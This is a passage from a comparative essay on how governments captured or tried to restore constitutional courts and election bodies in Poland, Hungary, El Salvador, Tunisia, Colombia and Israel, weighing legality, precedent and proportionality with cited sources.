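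The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw had criticised the captured Tribunal for a decade and had long held that Poland's president may not block lawfully elected judges. It had also reported to prosecutors that the choice of panels was being manipulated, and they opened a case. But it doubted that this order was lawful. The longest-serving judge stands in for the Tribunal's president only when the post is vacant or its holder cannot authorise another judge to do so, and neither was true. TVN24's *Kryzys w Trybunale. Helsińska Fundacja Praw Człowieka zabrała głos* reports the Foundation's view that appealing to necessity was in practice admitting that the order had no clear legal basis. The Foundation warned that the next Sejm could elect someone with a long judicial career, who could then suspend the Tribunal's leaders and take over in the same way.

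The Foundation's council disagreed with its board. Six of the council's eight members resigned, while the Foundation's president, Maciej Nowicki, stood by the statement, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Fala odejść z rady Helsińskiej Fundacji Praw Człowieka* (2026). Former presidents of the Tribunal backed the takeover as necessary to restore the Tribunal to its constitutional role. The European Commission called on Nawrocki to accept the judges parliament had chosen (iDNES.cz, 2026).

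On 18 November the judges' general assembly lifted Święczkowski's immunity from prosecution at the request of the prosecutor general, a post that Żurek also holds. Prosecutors accuse Święczkowski of exceeding his powers and obstructing the new judges, among other things, according to Deutschlandfunk (2026).

On 26 November a three-member disciplinary panel suspended Święczkowski for 12 months. Bentkowska, who presided, gave two main reasons. Święczkowski had kept out five judges who, in the panel's view, had held office since the day the Sejm elected them, and he had left the Tribunal without a draft budget, which could have stopped its work in January (TVN24's *Sąd dyscyplinarny zdecydował w sprawie Bogdana Święczkowskiego* (2026)). The panel also found Korwin-Piotrowska's order lawful, according to OKO.press' *TK zawiesił prezesa Święczkowskiego na 12 miesięcy* (2026).

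The other two members, Markiewicz and Taborowski, were among the five judges Święczkowski had kept out. His lawyers, including Skwarzyński, whom the Sejm had rejected in March, asked all three members to step aside. RMF24's *Jest decyzja ws. Święczkowskiego. Sąd dyscyplinarny TK poinformował* reports that Berek, another of the five, turned the request down. The panel also refused the lawyers a break to read the case file. Święczkowski replied that nobody may judge his own case, and he was right on this point. The Strasbourg court had raised the same objection to the Tribunal's 2017 ruling on the disputed judges. Bentkowska, Szostek and Patyra had all sworn their oaths before Nawrocki, so a panel of those three would at least have answered the objection about oaths.

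Święczkowski then took his complaint to the European Court of Human Rights (Super Express' *Bogdan Święczkowski zawieszony na rok. Co dalej z Trybunałem Konstytucyjnym?* (2026)). In May, the Tribunal had rejected that court's order to admit the four judges.

The Tribunal's new leadership says that about 1,100 cases are pending, some more than ten years old, and that under Święczkowski the Tribunal decided no citizens' complaints in 2026 (Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych* (2026)). If so, the old Tribunal was failing the people it was supposed to protect. But panels under the new leadership will include judges whose oaths half of Polish politics rejects, and the losing side in any case can challenge their right to sit, as Xero Flor challenged Muszyński's.

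### Hungary: the Seventeenth Amendment

Hungary's new government had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so it did not have to rely on a disputed legal interpretation. On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 54 percent of the vote and 70 percent of the seats. Turnout was 79 percent, higher than in 2022, and no party had ever won more votes in a democratic Hungarian election. But the two-thirds majority again owed much to an electoral system that rewards the winner. Sadurski (2026) notes in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment* that the result nearly mirrors 2022, when Fidesz turned 54 percent of the vote into 68 percent of the seats.

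In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which bars Orbán from returning to the post. On 22 June the government published a much larger package, the Seventeenth Amendment, and gave the public five days to comment. Parliament adopted it on 13 July by 139 votes to six, while Fidesz boycotted the session (bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026)). It took effect on 19 July. *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) sets out its main provisions.

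| Subject | Under Fidesz | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit for constitutional judges | None after 2013 | 70 |
| Their terms | 12 years | Nine years, with no re-election |
| President of the Constitutional Court | Chosen by parliament | Chosen by the judges |
| Review of tax and budget laws | Restricted | Restriction removed |
| Heads of the Kúria and the National Judicial Office | Nine-year terms | Six-year terms, with a stronger role for judges in nominations |
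| Budget Council | Could veto the state budget | No veto |
| Laws needing two thirds of parliament | About 35 subjects | Fewer; tax, public finances and state assets need only an ordinary majority |

Several of these changes limit Magyar's own government. The Court can again annul the government's budget and tax laws, and parliament no longer chooses the Court's president. Whichever party wins the next election will also be able to change tax policy without Tisza's consent, because fewer laws require a two-thirds majority.

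Other provisions removed particular people. The restored age limit ended the terms of four of the 15 constitutional judges on 1 September, including Péter Polt, the Court's 70-year-old president. The amendment had already ended the term of a fifth judge, Csaba Hende, Orbán's former defence minister. Restoring the limit was easy to defend because Fidesz had abolished it. But the judges affected had only about six weeks' notice, and Human Rights Watch compared the change with Fidesz's forced retirement of ordinary judges.

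Even the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that had long opposed Fidesz's changes, thought the age limit was the wrong tool. *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026), written for the group, argues that age has nothing to do with what was wrong with the Court. It would have ended the term of every judge whom the governing party had elected without meaningful participation by the opposition. This would have removed more judges, but for a reason related to the harm done to the Court.

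They also wanted the opposition to have a real say in choosing the replacements, with safeguards against obstruction. Instead, parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, a university professor, to Hende's seat with 138 votes, a few days after Tisza nominated him. ČT24 reports that Amnesty International objected that parliament had 60 days to fill the seat, and that one party had again chosen a judge without consulting lawyers or the other parties. Magyar said the choice reflected his aim of putting honest, independent-minded people into public office. Fidesz and its ally boycotted the vote because they considered the vacancy unlawful. Sonnevend had written about how to rebuild constitutional democracy without repeating the old faults.

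A party with two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament can still choose Constitutional Court judges alone, though Magyar may well choose better ones than Orbán did. The Court has also regained powers it had lost, so a later government with the same majority would gain more by capturing it.

### Removing the head of state

The amendment also ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, a former president of the Constitutional Court who had been head of state since 2024. A sentence in its final provisions removed him the day after the amendment took effect and required parliament to elect a successor to serve for at most five years or until a new constitution comes into force. Parliament had until 19 August to do so. Magyar's first choice, the chess player Judit Polgár, declined.

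Hungary's constitution already allowed impeachment, but only if the president had intentionally broken the law, and the Constitutional Court, which Polt led in June, conducts the process. Sulyok asked the same Court to rule on whether a constitutional amendment could cut short an official's term. *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) reports that seven judges stepped aside, citing conflicts of interest, and Polt took the case off the agenda. Sulyok's own side, Fidesz, had removed the protection he wanted in 2013, when it barred the Court from reviewing the content of amendments.

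He also wrote to the Venice Commission that the government wanted him gone because he could veto its laws or send them to the Court. The Commission visited Budapest in July and planned to take up the case in October.

In the Verfassungsblog article, the constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski defends Sulyok's removal as exceptional and temporary. She argues that he signed without comment a 2025 amendment that let the government suspend citizenship and restricted the rights of sexual minorities, and that he showed concern for the rule of law only when his own post was at stake. She also points out that the Fundamental Law already contained clauses ending the terms of named office-holders, including András Baka and the data protection commissioner. European courts ruled against Hungary in both cases, however, so these precedents count against the method. Her better argument is that the purpose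 differs, since Fidesz removed people who checked the government and Magyar removed someone who had not.

Human Rights Watch accepted that Magyar had a mandate to reverse Fidesz's packing of state institutions, but said that the ends "do not justify the means" under the rule of law. It criticised the five-day consultation and the decision not to use impeachment. The government replied that the situation was too urgent to wait, and that the measures were transitional fixes before an inclusive debate on a new constitution. Tisza also denied using authoritarian methods against its opponents.

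Urgency could explain removing Sulyok, who could have delayed every reform, but not the amendment's new 12-year limit on serving in parliament. The limit counts past service and will bar 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again. Fazekas and colleagues think Sulyok's removal could be justified, but they call the limit the amendment's most problematic provision because it falls hardest on the opposition and had nothing to do with restoring the courts.

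They also fault the government for being too timid about the Kúria. Fidesz had installed the court's president, András Zs. Varga, despite judges' clear opposition. The amendment left his removal to a vote by the judges. If the government sets the threshold at two thirds, as its statements suggest, he could stay in office even if most judges vote against him.

### Repair and precedent

In Poland, the lawful ways to restore the Tribunal depended on officials who benefited from leaving it as it was. A new statute needed the president's signature or the Tribunal's approval, new judges had to take their oath before the president, and the dispute over the oath went back to the Tribunal. A government that used only these routes might have had to wait until the last contested term ended. In Hungary, Magyar could lawfully change any rule, but Orbán had used the same power, and critics feared that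 a later majority could cut short the terms of the prosecutor general or the head of the audit office in the same way.

One reply to worries about precedent is that the precedent already exists, since Fidesz removed Baka without needing an example and Law and Justice invented the second set of judges in 2015. But precedent also affects how outsiders react. Kwaśniewski's essay attacks the European Commission for tolerating from Tusk what it punished in Law and Justice, and any future government that captures a court will be able to make the same charge. If human rights groups had kept silent about Hungary in 2026, they would have found it harder to object the next time.

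The Polish takeover set the more dangerous example because its method needs only an ordinary majority in parliament, a few vacancies and a judge with a long enough career, whereas Magyar's needs a two-thirds majority.

Fazekas and colleagues, following the Venice Commission, argue that a government may cut judges' terms short to restore the rule of law if it gives a clear justification, consults broadly beforehand, acts proportionately, and uses an independent procedure to choose successors. Hungary's Seventeenth Amendment fails the consultation condition and, so far, the condition on choosing successors. It also barely justifies Sulyok's removal, since the government's explanatory memorandum cites little beyond the voters' extraordinary mandate. Poland's takeover also had no independent procedure, though its supporters could fairly say that admitting judges the Sejm had elected was proportionate.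 Suspending the court's president for a year is harder to defend as proportionate.

Kim Lane Scheppele, a constitutional scholar, has suggested that European law could serve as an interim constraint while a country rebuilds its own law, according to Verfassungsblog's survey of the debate. Poland shows the weakness of this idea. By October 2026 the EU's Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the Venice Commission had all supported the government's main points, which strengthened the new judges' legal arguments. But these bodies could not make Nawrocki or Święczkowski comply, or get the new judges into the court's building.

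The most thorough proposal is a "constitutional reset" from the Stefan Batory Foundation, a Polish civil society organisation. Parliament would first change how it elects judges so that no single party could take over the Tribunal. It would then end all current terms, so each side would give up its judges, and fill every seat under the new rules (Interia's *Gorzkie słowa z Helsińskiej Fundacji Praw Człowieka* (2026)). The Helsinki Foundation in Warsaw considers this the only solution.

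But in 2024 the Venice Commission rejected the government's plan to end all the judges' terms, and a cross-party vote would not by itself answer its objection that judges are irremovable. The reset would also need Law and Justice's votes in the Sejm. Jarosław Kaczyński has opposed the deal and called for a change of government, and Jacek Nizinkiewicz, a Polish commentator quoted in Super Express, thinks the deal has little chance.

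In Hungary, the governing party, Tisza, can adopt a new constitution with its own votes, so cooperation with the opposition depends on the government's restraint. Fazekas and colleagues draw on Uitz (2026), in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*, for the idea of a constitutional "resettlement", in which a divided country works out a new social contract instead of receiving a text from the winners. The government has promised broad consultation and a referendum, but nothing obliges it to keep that promise. Drafting is due to begin in September 2026 and last a year or more.

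## El Salvador and Tunisia: judges and election officials removed outright

Fidesz and Law and Justice took over courts and watchdog bodies mostly through statutes and amendments they could defend as neutral rules about age, size or procedure. El Salvador's governing party dismissed all five of the country's constitutional judges in one evening. Tunisia's president suspended parliament in July 2021, then replaced the judicial council and the election commission by decree within ten months. The presidents of both countries were popular at the time, and both claimed to be defending the people against a corrupt political class.

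### The vote of 1 May 2021

Nayib Bukele won El Salvador's presidency in 2019, defeating the two parties that had held it for three decades, the right-wing Arena and the left-wing FMLN. Those parties still controlled the Legislative Assembly. In February 2020 he sent soldiers into its building to press deputies to approve a loan.

During the pandemic, the five-judge Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court struck down about a dozen of Bukele's orders and other measures. He refused to comply and accused the judges of wanting people to die. His approval rating has stayed above 75 percent since he took office, according to Sobreira's *How Courts Die*. On 28 February 2021 his party, New Ideas, won 56 of the Assembly's 84 seats, exactly the two thirds needed to elect or remove a Supreme Court judge. Allied parties brought his total to 64.

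The new Assembly dismissed the five judges and their alternates at its first session. *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General*, by Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo for the news site El Faro, reconstructs the day. Even people close to the party's leading deputies did not know the agenda the night before, and the leadership switched off opposition members' microphones during the session. The Assembly voted 64 to 19 for the dismissal, saying that the judges' rulings had hampered the health ministry during the pandemic and turned the Chamber into a "superpower" above the other branches.

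The Assembly then had to choose successors. The constitution calls for a list of 30 candidates from the National Council on the Judiciary, half of them nominated by lawyers' associations. Instead, the New Ideas leader in the Assembly read out five names that his own deputies had not seen. After a five-minute recess the Assembly elected all five, including an adviser to the presidency.

It also dismissed the attorney general, Raúl Melara, for alleged ties to Arena. Melara had been investigating pandemic spending in two ministries and the government's secret negotiations with the gang MS-13.

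The dismissed judges responded the same evening with a ruling, the Sala de lo Constitucional's *Mandamiento judicial de inconstitucionalidad* (2021). They held that the Assembly had given them no hearing and that displeasing the president is no ground for removing a judge. They ordered the ruling to take effect as soon as it appeared on social media, which avoided the problem Poland's Tribunal had faced when the government kept its judgments out of the official journal. El Salvador's gazette, the Diario Oficial (2021), published the dismissals in its 1 May issue.

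But the ruling could take effect only if the police respected it. At 9:35 p.m. an officer told the guards at the Supreme Court to keep the dismissed judges out, and the guard commander said he could not enforce the order. Shortly before eleven, police escorted the new judges into the building. They took control of the attorney general's office after midnight.

The United States, the Organization of American States and several human rights groups condemned the dismissals within a day. Bukele answered that his government was "cleaning out our house" and that this was none of their business.

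### A removal clause with no list of causes

Brasil de Fato reported that Bukele and the Assembly relied on Article 186 of the constitution, which lets two thirds of the Assembly remove Supreme Court judges "for specific causes previously established by the law". According to *Presidential reelection and unconstitutional mutations in El Salvador* (Hernández, 2025), that wording dates from a 1991 amendment meant to protect judges, but no Assembly ever passed the law that would list the causes. The new majority treated the lack of such a law as permission to remove judges for any reason.

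The political scientist Martin Nilsson, whom Sobreira cites, considers the removals technically constitutional. He blames a design that did not anticipate one party or coalition holding both the presidency and two thirds of the Assembly. Hernández disagrees, reading the clause to mean that the Assembly could not remove anyone without a listed cause.

The text favours Hernández, since it makes an earlier law a condition of removal. New Ideas had the votes to pass such a law, but it could have covered only later conduct. His reading has the awkward consequence that for thirty years the Assembly could not have used this clause even against a corrupt judge. But even if Nilsson's reading is correct, it would excuse only the dismissals. Article 186 gave the Assembly no reason to deny the judges a hearing or to skip the list of 30 candidates. Diego García-Sayán, the UN special rapporteur on judicial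 independence, said the decision lacked the minimum guarantees of due process (OHCHR (2021)).

Without the removals, staggered terms would have slowed Bukele down considerably. Supreme Court judges serve nine years. An earlier Assembly had elected one of the Chamber's five judges in 2014 and the other four in 2018, so New Ideas would have had to wait until 2023 to fill one seat and until 2027 to fill the rest. Judges chosen by Bukele's opponents would still have held a majority in the Chamber at the next presidential election, in early 2024. Staggered terms protect a court only if the rules on removing judges are followed.

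### Judges over 60

On 31 August 2021 the Assembly required lower-court judges to retire at 60 or after 30 years of service. Supporters said this would rid the courts of corrupt judges, although age is poor evidence of corruption. The law affected roughly a third of the country's judges, including Jorge Guzmán, who was investigating the army's 1981 massacre of civilians at El Mozote and had clashed with the government over access to military archives.

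Hungary's retirement rule had removed older judges whatever their views. The Salvadoran law let the Supreme Court keep older judges it considered necessary, so the newly captured court could decide which ones stayed. Sobreira reports that El Salvador's score on an index of how far courts constrain the executive, based on expert ratings, fell from 0.5 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2021 and 0.02 in 2024.

### The ruling on re-election

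Several articles of El Salvador's constitution guard against immediate re-election. Article 152 bars anyone from standing who was president for more than six months of "the period immediately prior". Article 75 strips political rights from people who promote a president's re-election, and Article 88 makes insurrection a duty if anyone violates the principle of alternation in office. Article 248 forbids amending that principle. In 2014 the Constitutional Chamber ruled that a former president must wait ten years before standing again.

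The new Chamber changed this on 3 September 2021, four months after its appointment, in a case brought by a lawyer who wanted Nancy Díaz de Martínez stripped of her political rights for backing Bukele's re-election in a newspaper interview. In the Sala de lo Constitucional's *Pérdida de derechos de ciudadanía* (2021), the judges dismissed the case because press reports were insufficient proof. Hernández argues that they should have stopped there, but they went on to reinterpret Article 152 and ordered the electoral tribunal to apply their new interpretation.

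They argued that Article 152 restricts candidates rather than presidents, so the "period immediately prior" is the term before the one in which a person runs. Bukele would run during the 2019–2024 term, and he had not been president from 2014 to 2019, so he could run again. On this reading a president may serve ten years in a row, whereas the 2014 ruling required him to stay out of office for ten years before returning.

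Hernández calls the distinction artificial because a president who seeks re-election is a candidate for the next term, and the clause mentions candidates only to set out who may run. Nilsson sees a loophole in the text for a president who resigns some months before the election, but he finds the result unacceptable because the constitution was meant to prevent it.

The judges also argued from popular sovereignty. They said that binding the people to a text written for the circumstances of decades ago was an excessive restriction disguised as legal certainty. This argument is too broad, because it would defeat any constitutional limit, including the ten-year maximum that the judges kept.

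The removal of the old judges and the way the new ones decided the case both match Landau and Dixon's signs of abusive judicial review. The new judges cited the Chamber's change of membership when they rejected the earlier interpretation. Their ruling was the strong form of abusive review because it lifted a limit that the Assembly had no lawful way to amend.

About twelve hours later the electoral tribunal announced that it would comply, according to La Prensa Gráfica's *TSE y Sala confeccionan reelección a la medida de Nayib Bukele* (2021). On the night of their dismissal, the old judges had warned that no effective check on elections would remain if both the Chamber and the tribunal followed the president. Alvarado and colleagues' sources said that Bukele's circle had discussed removing the tribunal's members in May as well, but this proved unnecessary once the Chamber was captured. Bukele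 won a second term in February 2024 with more than four fifths of the valid vote.

### The 2025 amendment

The 2021 ruling allowed only two terms, so a third required a change to the constitution. Salvadoran constitutional law had banned consecutive terms since the nineteenth century, and the 1886 constitution had made the ban unamendable, as El Salvador Now's *From Term Limits to No Limits* (2025) recounts. An ordinary amendment needed a simple majority in one Assembly and ratification by two thirds of the next, as DPLF's *La Constitución de El Salvador en peligro* (2024) explains, so voters always had an election in which to react before it was ratified.

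The governing party removed that delay first. Shortly before its term ended in April 2024, the outgoing Assembly approved a change that let a single Assembly amend the constitution with a three-quarters vote. The next Assembly, in which New Ideas held 54 of 60 seats, ratified the change in January 2025. Before the election, the Assembly had cut its size from 84 seats to 60, which Sobreira considers electoral manipulation.

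On 31 July 2025 deputies introduced, passed and ratified an amendment allowing indefinite re-election, by 57 votes to three. The amendment also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, abolished the second round of voting and brought the next election forward to 2027. Article 248 still protected alternation in office, but the 2021 ruling had reinterpreted alternation to mean little more than holding regular elections.

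Supporters of the amendment said that mayors and deputies could already seek re-election without limit and that voters should decide. Bukele added that most developed countries let their heads of government seek re-election indefinitely, but most of those countries have prime ministers, whom parliament can dismiss at any time. In June 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had advised that unlimited presidential re-election is incompatible with democratic principles because it favours abuse of presidential power.

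### The court that Tunisia never seated

Tunisia's 2014 constitution, written after the 2011 revolution, called for a constitutional court within a year of the first parliamentary elections, which were held in October 2014. Parliament, the judicial council and the president were each to choose four of its twelve members. A 2015 law required a two-thirds vote for parliament's choices, or 145 of 217 members, and said the three had to choose in turn.

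Parliament's parties could not agree on names that would win the required two-thirds vote. They elected one judge, in March 2018, and failed in every later vote. Because parliament had to go first, its deadlock also held up the other eight appointments and left Tunisia without a constitutional court.

In 2021 parliament voted to lower the threshold to three fifths. Kais Saied, a former law lecturer elected president in 2019, refused to sign the bill. He argued that the deadline for creating the court had long passed and that a court set up so late would be unconstitutional. By that reasoning, a parliament could escape a constitutional duty by missing the deadline.

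On 25 July 2021, amid a severe wave of Covid-19 and an economic crisis, Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. Crowds celebrated in the streets. He relied on Article 80 of the constitution, which gives the president emergency powers when the country faces imminent danger. The article requires that he inform the head of the constitutional court and that parliament remain in session throughout. After 30 days, the speaker or 30 members may ask the court whether the emergency still exists.

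Saied's suspension of parliament contradicted the constitution, but nobody had the authority to rule on it. When he extended his measures indefinitely in August, members of parliament who might have challenged them had no court to go to. Impeachment was also impossible because it required a constitutional court judgment. A provisional body could review bills but not presidential acts, and Saied abolished it in September by a decree that also barred legal challenges to his decrees.

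A sitting constitutional court might not have stopped Saied. Soldiers blocked the entrance to parliament, and in El Salvador a ruling issued within hours did not stop the new judges from taking office. But because Tunisia had no such court, its soldiers and civil servants never had to choose between the president and a judgment, and Saied could present his reading of Article 80 as one lawyer's opinion against another's.

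### The judicial council and the dismissed judges

In February 2022 Saied dissolved the Supreme Judicial Council, which oversaw judges' appointments and discipline, accusing it of corruption, bias and delaying cases about the political assassinations of 2013. He replaced it with a provisional council and gave himself a say in appointing and dismissing judges.

On 1 June he issued another decree that let him dismiss judges directly, and he dismissed 57 the same day. He accused them of offences ranging from corruption to obstructing terrorism investigations. Some of these charges were serious, but the judges had no hearing at which to answer them, and the decree barred them from appealing until criminal courts had reached a final verdict. In August the Administrative Court, which reviews the acts of public authorities, nevertheless suspended 49 of the dismissals, but the government did not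 reinstate the judges.

### A new appointer for the election commission

Tunisia's election commission had organised every national vote since the revolution. Under the 2014 constitution, parliament chose its nine members by a two-thirds vote for single six-year terms, and a third of the seats changed every two years. These were most of the standard protections, and Saied removed them with one decree in April 2022.

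The decree created a commission of seven: three people Saied would pick from the members of earlier commissions, three judges nominated by the provisional judicial council he had just created, and an information technology specialist. He presented the change as part of cleaning up institutions he said the parties had corrupted. According to Human Rights Watch's *Tunisia’s Electoral Commission Paves the Way for Kais Saied's Second Term* (2024), he has controlled the commission since then.

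The commission kept its name, its role and its authority over candidates. Saied gained control of it by decree, changing who appointed its members and ending the sitting members' terms, so he did not need to rewrite the rules on counting votes. If the sitting members had stayed, their staggered terms would have delayed his majority by years. Venezuela's government had gained control of its electoral council in a similar way, when friendly judges made the appointments that parliament could not.

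### The commission defies a court

The new commission was due to hold its first presidential election on 6 October 2024. In August it rejected 14 would-be candidates, citing too few endorsements (Larbi and Bounab, 2024, *Tunisia election body ignores court in presidential vote*, AFP). Three of them won on appeal at the Administrative Court: Abdellatif Mekki, a former health minister; Mondher Zenaïdi, a minister from before the revolution; and Imed Daïmi, a former member of parliament. The court had exclusive jurisdiction over such disputes, and its rulings were binding.

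On 2 September the commission published the same list it had issued in August, with only Saied and two former members of parliament, Zouhair Maghzaoui and Ayachi Zammel. Its head, Farouk Bouasker, said that the list was final. He gave several reasons:

- The commission had not received the rulings within the 48 hours that the electoral code allows, according to JURIST's *Tunisia civil society organizations criticize the electoral commission decision* (2024).
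- Some of the candidates faced criminal cases, including for falsifying endorsements.
- The commission was "the only body constitutionally entrusted with the integrity of the election" (MyJoyOnline).

On the first point, the court said it had sent the operative part of each ruling as soon as it was delivered. Its spokesman called the commission's refusal to implement the rulings unprecedented (Committee for Justice). The commission was also a party to the appeals and had tried to disqualify the judges, so it almost certainly knew the outcome. On the criminal cases, Human Rights Watch found that the commission had itself filed several complaints against Saied's opponents and critics, some of which led to convictions. If an accusation were enough to override a court, the commission could exclude a rival of Saied's by filing a complaint.

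Bouasker's last argument is the most far-reaching. The constitution did entrust the commission with elections, but if that placed it above the courts, candidates would have no way to get its mistakes corrected. The Salvadoran tribunal did the opposite in 2021, immediately obeying a captured court. Requiring election officials to follow the courts protects voters only while the courts are independent. Tunisia's Administrative Court was still independent when the commission stopped following its rulings.

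On 14 September the court again ordered the commission to reinstate two of the candidates, and warned that refusing could jeopardise the election's legitimacy (Reuters' *Tunisian court orders electoral commission to reinstate presidential candidates* (2024)). The warning mattered because the same court would hear challenges to the result.

Parliament had been elected under Saied's new constitution on a turnout of about 11 percent. On 27 September it voted by 116 to 12, with eight abstentions, to move election disputes from the Administrative Court to the ordinary appeal courts. The bill's stated purpose was "unifying the judicial framework", according to International IDEA's *Tunisia* (2024). There was no good case for making the change nine days before a vote, while one side was defying the existing court, though there may be one for having a single set of courts handle all such disputes.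 The law took effect during the campaign and left any challenge to the result to judges whom Saied had given himself the power to dismiss.

Police had arrested Zammel on the day the commission confirmed his candidacy, and he spent the campaign in detention. Saied won about 90 percent of the vote, with turnout below 30 percent. The constitution he had introduced in 2022 provided for a constitutional court, but the court still had no judges on election day.

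## Colombia, Israel and Germany: attempts that were blocked and rules made in advance

Like Nayib Bukele, Álvaro Uribe, Colombia's president from 2002 to 2010, was popular because violence had fallen, had allies who controlled Congress, and wanted more time in office than the constitution allowed. But the Constitutional Court ruled against him, and he left when his term ended. In Israel, a government that set out to control judicial appointments met resistance for almost four years and then lost its majority. In Germany, the main parties rewrote the rules protecting the Federal Constitutional Court before anyone had tried to capture it.

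### Colombia: the third term

Colombia's 1991 constitution allowed presidents a single four-year term. In 2004 Congress amended it to permit a second, and the Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 2005. Uribe won again in 2006. His supporters then collected about four million signatures for a referendum to let him run a third time. In September 2009 the House of Representatives approved the referendum bill with 85 votes, one more than it needed.

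Colombia's Constitutional Court has nine judges, who serve eight years and cannot be re-elected. The Senate elects each from a list of three names. The president draws up the lists for three seats, the Supreme Court for three, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, for the other three.

Despite staggered terms, by February 2010 the Senate had elected all nine sitting judges during Uribe's presidency, most of them since 2008. But Uribe did not control the lists of nominees. Two other courts had nominated six of the nine judges, and he was in open conflict with one of them, the Supreme Court. It was prosecuting dozens of his allies in Congress for ties to paramilitary groups, and in 2009 the press revealed that the president's intelligence agency had spied on its judges. A friendly Senate could only choose the most acceptable name on each list.

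On 26 February 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the referendum law by seven votes to two. Both dissenters came from Uribe's lists, and one of them, Mauricio González, had been his legal secretary. The third judge from his lists, María Victoria Calle, voted with the majority.

Much of the judgment concerned procedure. The referendum's promoters had spent more than six times the legal limit. Congress had also changed the question after people signed it, so that it applied to anyone who had been *elected* twice instead of anyone who had *served* two terms. Uribe would not have completed his second term until August 2010, too late for the original wording to let him run in that year's election. The judges also discounted the votes of five House members who had defied their party's instructions, which left the bill without a majority.

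The court also held that no referendum could allow a third term. Since 2003 it had ruled that Congress and voters may amend the constitution but may not use an amendment to replace it. In 2005 the judges had treated one re-election as an amendment. They reasoned that twelve years in office was different because the terms of the central bank's directors, the chief prosecutor and the judges themselves had been set on the assumption that presidents would leave sooner. A president who stayed that long would choose or influence most of the people meant to check him.

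One objection to the doctrine is that the constitution lets the court review amendments only for procedural defects, so the judges had created this power themselves. They also kept the question from voters, most of whom approved of Uribe. Captured judges can use similar reasoning to remove term limits, as Nicaragua's did in 2009. The procedural findings were enough to stop the referendum, and they are easier to defend than the doctrine.

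Uribe said the same evening that he accepted the ruling. His reasons can only be inferred, but defiance would have been difficult and of little use to his allies. The presidential election was three months away, and he would have needed election officials to hold an unlawful referendum before then. His coalition also had other candidates, including his former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, who was waiting to run. Santos won in June with 69 percent of the vote, so the governing parties kept the presidency.

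In 2015 Congress restored the ban on re-election and provided that only a referendum begun by citizens or a constituent assembly could lift it.

### Israel: a powerful court with few written protections

Israel has a set of Basic Laws instead of a single written constitution. The Knesset, its single-chamber parliament of 120 members, can change most of them by a simple majority. A coalition with 61 seats can therefore make the kind of changes for which Fidesz needed a two-thirds majority. Sobreira lists Israel with Venezuela, Hungary and Poland among the countries whose leaders have tried to weaken or control their highest court.

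The reformers' case begins with how the Israeli Supreme Court acquired its power. In 1992 the Knesset passed a Basic Law on human dignity and liberty by 32 votes to 21. Three years later the justices held that the Basic Law allowed them to annul ordinary statutes, although no law expressly gave them that power. They had already dropped most limits on who could sue the government and over what. They also annulled official decisions they found extremely unreasonable. Critics said this test let judges replace a minister's judgment with their own.

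Justices also helped to choose their colleagues through the Judicial Selection Committee, which had three justices, two ministers, two Knesset members and two representatives of the Israel Bar Association. From 2008 a Supreme Court appointment needed seven of the nine votes, so the three justices could together block any candidate. Simcha Rothman, one of the reform's architects, said, "It is inconceivable that judges should have a veto over who joins them" (Rosenberg 2026, *Knesset moves to dismantle Netanyahu government’s judicial reforms*).

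Rothman had a point, but under the seven-vote rule any three of the committee's four politicians could also block a candidate, so neither side could fill the court without the other. The reform's opponents also argued that weakening the court would remove almost the only check on a coalition, because Israel has no second chamber or presidential veto and the government normally controls the Knesset. The reformers had good reasons to want clearer limits on the court's powers, but those reasons did not justify letting the government choose the judges.

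### The 2023 plan and the protests

Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition took office at the end of December 2022, and Justice Minister Yariv Levin announced the plan days later. It would have let the coalition pack the court through a majority on the committee that selects judges. It would also have curbed the court's powers by requiring a near-unanimous full bench to annul a law, letting 61 members of the Knesset override such a ruling, and ending review for reasonableness.

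Hundreds of thousands of people joined weekly protests, and thousands of military reservists, including air force pilots, said they would stop volunteering for duty. On 26 March Netanyahu announced the dismissal of his defence minister, Yoav Gallant, who had called for a pause. Crowds filled the streets that night, and the main trade union federation called a general strike the next day. Netanyahu then suspended the selection bill, which was nearly ready for its final votes, and Gallant kept his post. No rule or court had stopped the bill, but reservists and unions had leverage because the state needed their work.

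The coalition went ahead with one part of the plan on 24 July 2023, when the Knesset passed an amendment barring courts from reviewing the reasonableness of decisions by the government and its ministers. The vote was 64 to 0 because the opposition boycotted it. In January, ten of eleven justices had ruled against the appointment of Aryeh Deri, a minister with a recent tax conviction, and several of them had used the reasonableness test. The amendment therefore weakened the courts after a ruling the majority disliked, which Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, treats as a usual sign that a court's independence is at risk.

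### The judgment of January 2024

For the first time in its history, Israel's Supreme Court sat with all 15 justices to hear the challenge to the amendment. On 1 January 2024, twelve of them held that the court could review a Basic Law in extreme cases. Eight voted to annul the amendment, finding that it severely harmed Israel's character as a democratic state.

Two of those eight, including the court's president, Esther Hayut, had retired in October but could still sign judgments for three months. Without them, the vote would have gone the other way, seven to six. The ruling gave the reformers new evidence for their complaint, since the justices now claimed authority over the nearest thing Israel has to a constitution. As in Colombia, the judges had to claim a power that no text gave them to protect their existing powers.

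The government, by then at war in Gaza, did not try to reinstate the amendment. Two days after striking it down, the justices decided, by six votes to five, that another Basic Law amendment would apply only from the next Knesset. This second amendment made it harder to declare a prime minister unfit for office, and the majority found that the coalition had written it for Netanyahu personally.

### The 2025 selection law

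In March 2025 the Knesset passed a milder version of the selection plan, and the opposition again boycotted the final vote. Two lawyers, one chosen by the coalition and one by the opposition, replaced the Bar Association's two representatives. A Supreme Court appointment now needed five votes, including at least one from each political side, so the justices lost their veto. According to Karmel in *In preliminary vote, Knesset backs repeal of law*, the coalition, the opposition and the judges each gained a veto over lower-court appointments.

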